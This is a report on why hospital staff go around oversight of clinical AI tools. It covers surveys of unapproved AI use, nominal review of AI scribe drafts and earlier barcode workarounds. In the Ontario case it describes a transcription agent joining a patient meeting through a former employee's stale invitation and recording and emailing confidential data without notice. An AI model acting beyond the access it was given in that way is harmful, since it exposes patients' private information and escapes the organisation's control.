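# Why clinical staff work around AI oversight, and how hospitals can reduce it

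## What oversight of clinical AI is and how staff go around it

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft notes, summarise records, flag urgent scans and suggest diagnoses. AI governance is the set of rules, roles and procedures a health organisation uses to decide which of these tools its staff may use, for what purposes, and with what checks. An oversight step is any point at which someone must approve, check, record or report the use of AI. Staff sometimes go around these steps, usually because a step gets in the way of work they need to finish.

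One physician in Sweden typed a patient's history, examination findings and test results into ChatGPT, leaving out identifying details, and got back a list of possible diagnoses. This account comes from *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on written answers collected between December 2023 and January 2024 from 357 physicians who already used AI at work. The physicians mostly reached ChatGPT through personal accounts on their own devices, and several described it as a second opinion. Their employers had not procured it, and it had not gone through conformity assessment, the check that European Union law requires before anyone uses software for diagnosis. Petersson and colleagues concluded that physicians turned to such tools mainly because they lacked approved ones.

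A workaround is a deliberate departure from a prescribed procedure to get past an obstacle and finish the work. Workarounds were common in medicine before AI. *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026) describes how clinicians photographed wounds on their own phones and sent the pictures over messaging apps before hospitals had a secure way to share images. In this report, a bypass is a workaround that either skips an oversight step or leaves it recorded as done when it provided no oversight.

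Shadow AI is AI that people use for work without their organisation's approval. Petersson and colleagues define it more narrowly, counting a tool only if it lacks conformity assessment and also lacks procurement, endorsement or oversight by the organisation. A doctor who privately subscribes to a certified diagnostic app would be using shadow AI under the wider definition but not under theirs. An approved tool is one that the organisation has authorised for stated uses, and approval for one use does not extend to others.

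### The kinds of tool

Most evidence on bypassing oversight concerns chatbots, AI scribes, and diagnostic or alerting software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot respond to typed instructions, called prompts, on almost any subject. AI scribes draft the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. The National Health Service (NHS) in England calls them ambient voice technology, and The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* counts 27 different ones in use there. Diagnostic and alerting software analyses scans, test results or records and flags a suspected disease or a patient at risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

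These tools reach clinical staff in different ways. A program that checks brain scans for bleeding generally has a regulator's clearance and a written purpose when it reaches a hospital. Doctors can open a chatbot in a web browser, though it has no stated clinical purpose. AI scribes fall somewhere between the two, and what they do can change because their makers can add features that use the same language model after a hospital has bought the scribe.

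### An AI scribe from approval to incident report

When an English hospital wants to introduce a scribe, approval begins with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only summarises a consultation for the clinician to correct is not a medical device. A scribe that offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses is one, even if the manufacturer adds a disclaimer, and so is a scribe that only summarises but whose manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis.

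NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks the hospital to appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and a hazard log, and assess the risks to patients' data, with help from IT, cybersecurity and privacy staff. NHS England also keeps a national registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, so the hospital still has to decide whether to use a product. In an American hospital, a committee would more likely review the scribe. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, issued by the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI, suggests a group that draws on executives, clinicians, IT and privacy specialists, and people who handle incident reports. Hospitals follow this guidance by choice. The Joint Commission has since built a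 voluntary certification on it, as 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* reports.

A doctor bypasses all of this oversight by running an unapproved scribe app on a personal phone in a hospital that requires approval. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, quotes the British health minister Wes Streeting, who had heard "down the pub" that some clinicians were already recording consultations this way before their practice or hospital had caught up. This is hearsay, and Streeting presented it as such.

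Approval limits how a tool may be used. The manufacturer defines the intended purpose, and the hospital committee can set tighter limits, which IT staff may be able to enforce by switching features off. Users can still exceed these limits with many AI scribes because the scribes accept free-text instructions. NHS England warns that a user can take the product beyond its intended purpose without meaning to. A doctor bypasses oversight by doing this deliberately, for example by asking a scribe the hospital approved for notes which diagnosis fits the conversation, then copying the answer into the plan.

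Some stroke programs, for example, flag brain scans with a suspected blockage in a large artery so that a specialist looks at them sooner. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to clinicians, stresses that the programs do not diagnose and do not remove any scan from the specialist's list. A doctor who treats the absence of a flag as an all-clear is therefore using the software beyond its intended purpose. American clinicians may use medical products outside the labelled indication, as BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software* notes, so any rule the doctor breaks will often be the hospital's own.

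Professionals also disagree about whether clinicians should use AI only for its designed purpose. In the survey pilot *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, one respondent pointed out that doctors already prescribe diabetes medicines for weight loss. Others answered that only the designed use is likely to have had a safety evaluation. I don't think the drug comparison settles the question, because a hospital can test a tool for a second use before permitting it, and a doctor who improvises skips that test.

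Once the scribe is in use, NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires the clinician who used it to check the notes every time, soon enough for a meaningful review, and correct mistakes before anything enters the record. The errors can involve only a few words. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, collected cases in which one scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another of similar name and another left out a consultant's instruction about a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

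Staff bypass this step through nominal review, in which a doctor clicks "approve" on a note without reading it and the system records a review. This is very hard to detect from outside. The Next Web reports that patients often noticed the errors Healthwatch collected, so clinicians had probably approved those notes, but the records would look the same whether they had skipped the check or missed the errors while reading. A clinician may also read the whole draft and believe it too readily. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking is called automation bias, and it can undermine a review done in good faith.

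Monitoring can catch problems that no single check would reveal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, where someone corrects one output for one patient, from systemic oversight, where someone watches performance across many cases. It adds a compliance layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts. In the paper's example, AI software highlights possible bleeding on head scans. Radiologists or emergency doctors review what it highlights, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a decline in accuracy over time. For an AI scribe, the hospital's safety team would audit samples of notes, read incident reports, and pass concerns about a medical device to the MHRA.

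The safety team depends on staff to report when AI was involved in an incident. A doctor might report that a patient received the wrong drug, know that the wrong name came from the AI scribe's draft, and write only "documentation error". A team looking for a pattern in the scribe's mistakes would then miss this one. The omission is not necessarily a cover-up. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, found signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are immature (*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*).

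### What is not a bypass

Any of these steps can fail even when nobody goes around it. In the London case that Nolan reports, a healthy man in his twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. An AI tool called Annie had produced a summary for his record that listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and attributed the source document to a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. According to an NHS representative, a member of staff had spotted the false summary and started correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version by mistake.

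If that account is right, the review took place but its result was lost, so this was an honest error. The account comes from the service that made the mistake, and a critic could fairly reply that any tired reviewer will eventually miss errors from software that invents a hospital. That is a reason to doubt the safeguard, but it doesn't mean the reviewer evaded it.

Staff may also exceed a tool's limits because they do not know about them. The FDA wrote its letter about stroke software because information from real-world use suggested that clinicians might not know what the programs were for. A doctor who does not know the limit may do the same thing as a colleague who is cutting corners, with the same risk to the patient, but is not deliberately departing from a procedure.

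Refusing to use AI is not a bypass either. A doctor who turns the scribe off and types the note has no AI output to check, and NHS England expects clinicians to judge whether a scribe suits a highly sensitive conversation. A hospital may object to refusal for other reasons, such as cost or slower work, but these are not failures of oversight.

### When no rule covers the use

The hard case is AI use that the organisation has neither permitted nor forbidden. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff were using them for clinical work although the VA had not settled which clinical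 uses were permissible. Inspectors counted 135 prompts in an internal app where staff shared them, and classed 79 as clinical. Of those 79, 56 were for writing clinical notes.

The VA was piloting an AI scribe for much the same job. It had classed the scribe as "high-impact", a federal category that requires testing before deployment, user training, human oversight and continuing monitoring. It had not put the chatbots in that category, and its AI leaders compared them to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot composes new text, including entries for a medical record. Two VA doctors could therefore produce similar notes, one using the scribe with all of these safeguards and the other using a chatbot with hardly any, and neither would have bypassed any oversight. The VA's incident reporting system had no category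 for AI, so a report would not have distinguished the two cases either.

Calling the second doctor's note a bypass blames a clinician for breaking a rule that managers never made, though a wrong drug name puts the patient at the same risk whichever tool drafted it. The lack of a rule also means different things in different places. NHS England tells clinicians whose organisation has no policy on scribes to speak to the IT, clinical safety or information governance team, so an English doctor who finds no rule is at least told to ask. The VA had handed out the chatbots itself, run training on their use in health care and hosted the forum where staff swapped prompts, so a reasonable doctor there would assume they had permission.

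The Swedish physician with the de-identified case may belong partly here too. European law gives grounds for calling the use unauthorised, but the questionnaire did not ask what employers allowed. The physician could have given the same answer whether the hospital banned the use, had a policy the physician had never seen, or had no policy.

### The three questions of a mandate

The VA's chatbots lacked a mandate, which is a statement of who may permit a use of AI, who must check it, and who answers for the result. A mandate is unclear when it omits one of these, when its parts contradict each other, or when staff do not know them. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that oversight in general does not arise incidentally, and that an organisation has to designate people for it and train them.

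For an AI scribe in England, the first two questions are fairly easy to answer. The organisation permits the tool, and the clinician who used it checks the draft. The third is harder. The clinician is accountable for the accuracy of the record, but the hospital or practice may still be liable if a patient sues, because it cannot hand its duty of care to someone else. NHS England describes liability for AI as largely uncharted, with little case law. The position looks no clearer in the United States, where *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) finds it uncertain who is responsible for setting the rules, validating the models and paying when things go wrong.

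At the VA, local staff could develop or acquire AI tools without formal approval, and one AI leader told inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". When a clinician prompts a chatbot, the lowest level is that clinician, who approves the use, checks the output and takes sole responsibility for it.

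## How often AI is used outside oversight and what harm is recorded

Published estimates of how common unapproved AI is in health care range from 17% to more than 70%. Much of the spread arises because some surveys asked staff about their own behaviour, while others asked managers whether unapproved AI had been found in their organisation.

### What staff say about themselves

In December 2025, the polling firm CITE Research surveyed 518 people at American hospitals and health systems (256 care providers and 262 administrators) for Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that sells an AI tool for answering clinical questions. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* reports that 40% of respondents had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work but had not used it, and another 17% admitted using one. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*,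 administrators admitted using one slightly more often than care providers, at 19% against 15%.

In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) also says that one in ten had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care, but doesn't clearly specify the group this refers to. Fierce Healthcare interprets it as one in ten of all respondents, which would be about 52 people. Only about 38 providers admitted using an unapproved tool for anything, so some of the 52 would have to be administrators, which is possible because some administrators had clinical backgrounds. If the figure means one in ten of those who admitted unapproved use, it is about nine people.

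The reasons staff gave for using unapproved tools come from the same small groups. Among those who had used such tools, 45% of providers and just over half of administrators wanted a faster workflow, according to Healthcare Dive. Another 27% of providers and nearly 40% of administrators cited better functions or the lack of an approved tool. Curiosity was the reason for 10% of administrators and 26% of providers, which is only ten of the 38 providers.

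In the survey, more administrators (88%) than providers (73%) said they were at least aware of their organisation's main AI policies. These totals combine the top three of five possible answers, which were being aware of the main policies, being very familiar with them, and having helped to write them. Healthcare Dive reports that many workers do not know their organisation's AI policies, but the figures it cites, 29% of providers and 17% of administrators, cover only those who chose the first of these three answers. The 73% may still overstate what providers know, because Peter Bonis, Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, suggested that they might have the rules on AI scribes in mind and not know what else counts as AI policy.

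A smaller survey, at a hospital with a different stance on AI, found much higher use. For *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to all 70 hospitalists (clinicians who look after admitted patients) at one large American teaching hospital in August 2025. Of the 54 who replied, 36 (two-thirds) used AI in their clinical work. Bagla and colleagues think this overstates the true rate, because people who don't use AI have less reason to answer a survey about it. If none of the 16 who didn't reply used AI, the rate would be 51%.

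Of the 36 users, 28 relied mostly on OpenEvidence, a free tool for medical professionals that draws its answers from medical journals and guidelines. Only four named ChatGPT. Nearly all had used AI to look up clinical questions, list possible diagnoses or choose tests and treatments, though most did so "rarely", which the survey defined as up to a quarter of the time. The question did not specify a quarter of what, so a doctor who consulted AI on every difficult case but saw few such cases could have given the same answer as one who hardly used AI at all.

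The hospital had neither endorsed nor blocked any AI tool. The tools staff used were shadow AI in the sense that nobody had approved them, but nothing in the study suggests that the users broke a rule. Seven of the 18 non-users said they avoided AI partly because the hospital had not endorsed it or built it into its records system.

The two surveys provide little evidence that unapproved AI use is concentrated among young doctors. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026), a companion article, reports that 14% of providers with under five years' experience had used an unapproved tool, compared with 15% of all providers. Among the hospitalists, 80% of those aged 35 or under used AI, compared with 59% of those over 35. With only 54 people in that survey, the gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real.

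### What managers say about their organisations

Surveys of managers produce the highest figures. Imprivata, which sells software that controls who can log in to hospital systems, commissioned a survey of 250 American health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Of these, 72% said that people in their organisation deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally" (Pennic, 2026, *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*). Agents are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, such as looking up a record and then sending a message.

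The headline and *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) both leave out the last three words of that answer, which are important. A leader who knew of one unapproved app in one department could truthfully agree, and so could a leader whose whole hospital ignored the rules.

The survey also asked only about approval by IT, and in some organisations someone else may approve AI tools. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) reports that 73% of leaders in organisations with a chief AI officer said agents could go into use without IT approval. That might mean these officers have little control, but it could equally mean that they approve tools themselves, in which case some of the 72% had oversight from someone other than IT.

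In a survey published in November 2026, Paubox, which sells secure email to health care organisations, asked 151 leaders about software that their staff had written with AI coding assistants. Seventy per cent had found such software handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security staff, according to *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026). A typical example would be a script that moves data from one system to another. Such a script may not use AI when it runs, so this 70% does not measure the same thing as Imprivata's 72%.

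Nearly nine in ten of the same leaders said that code of this kind normally gets a security or compliance check before anyone uses it on patient data. Pogorelec points out that the two answers are compatible, because reviewers see only the code that someone submits. An organisation can therefore have a near-perfect review rate and still miss every tool that staff don't submit.

### Why the figures do not add up to a rate

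Surveys of unapproved AI use can measure different things, so averaging their results would not give a meaningful figure. For example, if one nurse uses an unapproved chatbot at a shared desk and forty colleagues notice, a survey of users would count the nurse, a survey of encounters would count the forty colleagues, and a survey of managers would count the whole hospital.

Definitions of "unapproved" also differ between surveys, and some leave respondents to decide what it means. Wolters Kluwer publishes no definition of an unauthorised tool, and 27% of the providers it surveyed were either unsure of the details of their AI policies or unaware of any, so some could have used an unapproved tool without knowing it. Petersson and colleagues use a narrower definition, which would exclude some tools that other surveys count.

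The wording of a survey question can change the result considerably. Wolters Kluwer cites another survey in which 58% of frontline health system staff had used generic, free AI tools for work in the previous month. That is more than three times the 17% who admitted using an unauthorised tool in its own survey. The samples differ, and some employers allow free tools, but respondents could also answer the first question without admitting that they had broken a rule. Wording also affects surveys of general AI use. The American Medical Association reported in 2026 that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. Ashoo (2026) found in *Disclosure Without Control* that this total combined 72% who used at least one of 17 listed applications with 9% who were not sure which ones their practice used.

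*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The study covered all kinds of work, and clinical staff may be more careful than office workers. They may also have more to lose by admitting it, since a hospital can treat the same act as a privacy breach. Under-reporting probably makes the 17% too low, but keen users are more willing to answer surveys, which pushes the figure up. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

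Most of the sponsors sell a remedy. Wolters Kluwer recommends its own AI product at the end of its report, and Imprivata uses its report to argue for the kind of access control it sells. Heidi, which makes an AI scribe, announced that 83% of clinicians had adopted AI ahead of official policy (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi Health Releases Pressure Points 2026 Report on Global Clinical AI Adoption*). Because using AI before a policy exists does not break one, this figure does not measure policy violations.

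Sponsorship affects how the data are presented, though none of this shows that the sponsors made them up. Wolters Kluwer's press release rounds 17% up to "nearly 20 percent". Its report also prints $7.42 million in large type as the average cost of an AI security breach in health care, although the text beside it gives that figure as the average for security breaches in general.

Computer logs record AI use that people may not admit to. Black, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center*, analysed 30,503 conversations that staff at Stanford's children's hospital had with an approved chatbot between April 2024 and February 2025. Most involved emails, documents and other office work, but in 5.9% staff asked for medical knowledge. One user described a patient on three anti-seizure drugs who had abdominal pain and constipation,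 and asked for a possible diagnosis.

The study counted 98% of the users whose role the hospital could identify as non-clinicians, but that group included nurses. Black and colleagues also suggest that some of these questions came from the few doctors on the system or from staff preparing insurance requests, so the questions may be less alarming than the 98% figure makes them sound. The logs are good evidence that people use an approved tool for more than office work, but they can't be used to measure how many people use unapproved ones.

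A hospital could estimate the use of outside chatbots by counting connections to them from its own network. This would miss anyone using a phone on a mobile connection, and many of the Swedish physicians used personal devices, as Rader and Brownstein point out. The VA inspectors' count of clinical prompts had a similar limit because it covered only prompts that staff had chosen to share.

The surveys show that unapproved AI is present in many American health organisations and that a sizeable minority of staff admit to using it. They do not support a single rate, let alone a trend, because each used a different question.

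### The Ontario breach

A breach at a Canadian hospital shows how an unapproved tool can access patients' information without anyone intending to break a rule. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario describes the events in a 2025 letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*.

A physician at the hospital had used his personal email address in a meeting group, contrary to hospital policy. He left in June 2023, but the organiser of the hepatology rounds, an online meeting where doctors discuss patients with liver disease, did not remove him from the invitation. It was still in his private calendar in September 2024, when he installed Otter.ai, a transcription app that can read a user's calendar and join the meetings it finds there. On 23 September the app used the link in the old invitation to join the rounds and recorded them without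 notice.

The doctors discussed seven patients that day, and the transcript included names, diagnoses and treatment. Otter.ai then emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to the 65 people on the invitation, which is how the hospital found out. When the hospital contacted them, 53 said they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital reported the breach and wrote to patients on 17 December, twelve weeks after the meeting.

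Oversight failed at the approval step. The hospital had not approved Otter.ai, but its approval process had no control over someone who no longer worked there. Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, stresses that the physician had stopped attending the rounds and that the app attended as his agent. The commissioner's letter describes the recording as inadvertent. The incident was therefore unapproved AI use but probably not a bypass, which has to be deliberate. The physician broke a rule by using his personal address, but that was at least a year before he installed the app, and the letter gives no reason for it.

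Either of two ordinary safeguards would have prevented the breach: a work email address that stopped working when he left, or an update to the guest list by the organiser. Someone in the meeting might also have spotted the app among the participants. The hospital has since told staff to look for such tools and remove them before discussing patients.

Much of the hospital's response targeted disobedient staff, who were not the cause. It warned employees of personal fines of up to $200,000 and used a firewall to block AI scribe sites on its premises, but the firewall would not obviously stop Otter.ai from joining a meeting on behalf of someone elsewhere. The commissioner's office recommended measures that fit the facts better. It called for a virtual lobby, where the host has to admit each participant, and an audit of how the hospital withdraws access from people who leave. It also told the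 hospital to ask Otter.ai directly to delete the recording. The hospital had left that request to the physician, who never replied.

### Recorded harm to patients

The Ontario case is on record partly because the app emailed evidence of the incident to dozens of people. The incident breached confidentiality, but the letter mentions no effect on anyone's treatment. Other recorded harms from unapproved AI also tend to involve data. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites IBM's finding that one in five organisations across industries had suffered a data breach because of shadow AI.

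*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a Romanian survey of 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital, conducted between January and March 2026. Fifty-six of them used generative AI, nearly always ChatGPT, to write clinical documents at least weekly. Thirty-six of those 56 had encountered at least one clinically relevant error, such as a wrong dose or an invented finding. The questionnaire defined this as an error that could have affected a patient's care if it had entered the record uncorrected.

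Users noticed these errors, so many were presumably near misses. The same users checked an average of 70% of the AI's drafts line by line. Nobody knows how many errors were in the other 30%, and users who checked less would tend to report fewer. The survey shows that regular users commonly encounter dangerous drafts, but it did not measure how often those drafts harmed patients.

An injury caused by AI use outside oversight would be hard to trace. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot on a personal phone about a drug dose, believes a wrong answer, and prescribes it. The hospital's records would show a prescription in the doctor's name, but the conversation would be in a private account. An investigator would find the prescribing error, but would learn about the chatbot only if the doctor admitted both the error and the use of an unapproved tool. Even an honest report may be hard to find later if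 the incident form has no category for AI, as at the VA. It would still be unclear whether the doctor would have made the same mistake with a textbook.

Many patients do not know whether AI was used in their care, so they are poorly placed to report it in a complaint. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether their health care providers had ever used AI in their care. According to Ashoo, 16% said yes and 46% did not know.

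For these reasons, a thin record of injuries is weak evidence that injuries are rare. We would expect few recorded injuries if unapproved AI seldom hurt anyone, but also if it hurt people fairly often and their doctors said nothing. Frequent and severe injuries would be harder to hide, since lawsuits and inquests examine how decisions were made. Between those extremes, the records are little help in estimating how often patients are harmed. A hospital could learn more by asking about AI use in every serious incident review, even when no one has raised it.

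### Benefits and unmet needs

Some unapproved use probably helps patients. Rader and Brownstein note that AI models built for diagnostic reasoning have outperformed clinicians on complex published cases. A doctor who consults a capable model about a puzzling patient may think of a disease they would otherwise have missed. Such a success is as invisible as an injury, because nobody writes down where the idea for the diagnosis came from.

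There is little direct evidence of benefit. Bagla and colleagues did not record whether the AI's answers were accurate or whether the hospitalists followed them. Stoiacovici and colleagues found that, after adjustment for measured differences, regular AI users scored 4.8 points lower than other staff on a 100-point scale of documentation burden. The plausible range ran from 12.1 points lower to 2.6 points higher. Regular users may have saved time, but the survey was too small to tell.

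There is a stronger case that unapproved use reveals unmet needs. Most of the hospitalists chose a specialised tool that draws on medical literature, though they could have opened any chatbot. This suggests that they wanted quick, sourced answers to clinical questions and that the hospital's own resources did not fully provide them, although Bagla and colleagues could not rule out that marketing or a colleague's recommendation led them to the tool. The Swedish physicians also used AI to make up for gaps in their employers' systems.

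*Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a children's hospital that saw consumer chatbots spreading, concluded that its staff needed one that could handle patient information securely, and launched its own as early as November 2023. Rader and Brownstein argue that where institutions respond slowly, unmet need and unmonitored risk grow together. If they are right, a hospital that only blocks an unapproved tool removes whatever help it gave and leaves staff with the problem they were using it to solve.

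## How time pressure turns a safety check into an obstacle

Researchers observed hospital staff working around safety checks on the wards long before those checks involved AI. The usual sequence starts when a check delays an urgent task. Someone finds a quick way past the check and nothing bad happens, so they do it again. Colleagues pick up the practice, and eventually nobody thinks of it as breaking a rule. The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

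### From a quick fix to a normal practice

*Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* (Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theory of workarounds by the information systems researcher Steven Alter. The theory treats a workaround as ordinary problem-solving, in which a person notices an obstacle, thinks of ways past it, picks one, carries it out and deals with the consequences. For example, a doctor with six patients waiting might have to approve an AI scribe's draft before she can send a referral. She could read the draft, postpone the referral, or click "approve" without reading. Only the last option lets her send the referral and see the next patient without delay.

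She is also unlikely to tell anyone that the review step was too slow. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, spent 239 hours watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which were chosen for their reputation for good nursing. They recorded 166 problems in which something a nurse needed was missing or something got in the way. One night-shift nurse, for example, ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. In 93% of cases the nurses did only what was needed to continue the task, which Tucker and Edmondson call first-order problem solving. In only 7% did they also address the cause, called second-order problem solving, even though mentioning the problem to a manager was enough to count.

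The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures of this kind, so they had good reason to want them fixed. But reporting a problem took time away from patients, while solving it alone felt satisfying. Most of the 12 nurses Tucker and Edmondson interviewed also thought their manager expected them to solve problems themselves. As a result, managers heard little about the problems and had no reason to change anything. The study is better evidence that nurses leave problems unreported than that they bypass safety checks, since most of the problems were things like missing supplies.

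In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents at a Danish national laboratory, offered an explanation for why staff repeat the fix. Rules never settle every detail of a job, and workers fill in the rest by trial and error. Their wish to save effort and their managers' wish to save money both push them towards the limit of safe operation. Safety campaigns push them back, but only while someone keeps the campaigns going.

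People rarely notice how close to the limit they are, because dangerous systems usually have several layers of protection. If one person skips a layer, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. A doctor might approve an AI-drafted medication list without reading it because a pharmacist will look at it, while the pharmacist assumes the doctor has read it. Either shortcut would be fairly safe if the other person did the full check. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in separate departments had each made sensible savings without seeing how the savings combined.

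The safety researcher René Amalberti and his colleagues applied the idea of drift to health care. In their account, violations become routine because they save staff time and help managers meet their targets, so managers tolerate or even encourage them. After a while, neither group notices the violations. Amalberti and his colleagues think hospitals cannot eliminate violations and should manage them by relaxing some rules, getting colleagues to check each other more, and restraining the few dangerous individuals.

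The least certain part is how a shortcut spreads from one person to a whole ward. *'Broken hospital windows'* (Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite, 2018) discusses whether visible rule-breaking in hospitals invites more of it, as criminologists have argued about broken windows and petty crime. It presents this as an idea worth studying, not a finding. The idea may also fit AI less well than other hospital technology, because colleagues can see a barcode taped to a door frame but can't see that a doctor approved a note without reading it. That practice would have to spread mostly by word of mouth.

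### Barcode checks on medicines

The best-documented earlier case is the barcode check many hospitals added to drug rounds. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the prescription. If either doesn't match, the computer displays a warning or sounds an alarm.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these checks at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008). They watched nurses on their rounds, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, and joined one hospital's exercise to list the ways the process could fail. They also analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

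Researchers studying barcode checks on medicines found 15 kinds of workaround. Nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to door frames, carts or their own belts and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some carried scanned medicines for several patients on one cart, and some muted the alarms to avoid disturbing anyone. Hospitals often required a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, but the second nurse sometimes confirmed without looking, so review could be nominal years before hospitals had AI scribes.

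Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 probable causes of the workarounds. Patients chewed their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode. The researchers thought that none of the workarounds were malicious and that poor design had encouraged many of them.

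According to the logs, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. The system allowed nurses to proceed when a barcode would not scan, provided they gave a reason, so an override was not necessarily a bypass. Of the 31,772 medicine overrides with a usable reason, 24,620 were for unspecified scanning failures and another 5,062 were for missing or unreadable barcodes. Nurses attributed only 35 to scanning being slower or more difficult than other methods.

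Time pressure probably mattered more than these figures suggest, because the nurses supplied the reasons themselves, and "would not scan" is easier to defend than "took too long". The two reasons also overlap, since a nurse who gives up after the third failed scan has both a faulty barcode and too little time. Scans of a copied barcode on a nurse's belt did not show up in the logs as workarounds either, because the computer recorded them as correct. When Koppel and colleagues combined all their sources, they linked slow or difficult scanning to 14 of the 15 kinds of workaround.

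They advised that following the policy should almost always be easier than working around it. They report that changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several workarounds in the hospitals they studied, but they don't say by how much.

The problem persisted years later. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study in which researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines and saw departures from the barcode policy in more than half of their observations. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, found that the many steps of scanning still slowed nurses down, although some studies reported that it saved time compared with paper. These findings show that newer equipment did not solve the problem by itself, but judging whether a particular redesign worked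 would require observing the same wards before and after it.

### Workarounds of hospital information systems

Barcode checks take seconds and mainly involve nurses. Doctor and colleagues studied the wider computer systems that hospitals use for records, test results and orders. They interviewed 14 physicians, nine nurses and three health information technicians at three German hospitals and one American one, for 29 minutes on average. They coded the transcripts, grouped the coded passages into themes, and identified 18 conditions that lead to workarounds.

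Fourteen of the antecedents affect staff directly. Some are organisational, such as weak IT support and too few computers. Others involve people, including their skills and habits, or software that may be hard to use or unable to exchange data with other systems. The other four affect staff indirectly: regulation, funding, the small number of software suppliers, and the hospital's ownership and management.

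Time pressure contributes to many of the 18, though it isn't one of them. One interviewee arrived first in the morning and waited three to eight minutes for a computer to start. Staff shared passwords to avoid repeatedly logging in and out. Another interviewee left out parts of a patient's history when the patient was going to be admitted anyway, assuming that colleagues on the ward would record everything again. Rasmussen described the same reliance on a later check. It fails here if the ward staff assume that the first account was complete.

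The interviews are good evidence of how staff explain their behavior but weaker evidence of its causes, because most people would sooner blame a slow computer than their own impatience. Doctor and colleagues recruited through hospitals where they already had contacts and relied on senior staff to recommend people involved in computer projects, who may have been unusually alert to the software's faults. The researchers also proposed links between the antecedents and people's intentions but did not test them quantitatively.

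### What a check costs the person who does it

A sensible clinician might skip a worthwhile check because it uses up much of the time the AI saves. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a doctor approves 20 AI-drafted notes per shift, the scribe saves her two minutes of typing per note, and a proper check takes 90 seconds. Checking every note takes 30 minutes, which is three-quarters of the time she saved and almost as much as the nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied lost to all their daily problems.

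Now suppose that one note in 200 contains a serious error that the check would catch. The doctor would find one error every ten shifts on average, after five hours of checking. The checking immediately makes her finish late or keep patients waiting. The benefit goes to a patient she may not see again, and she may never learn what would have happened without the check.

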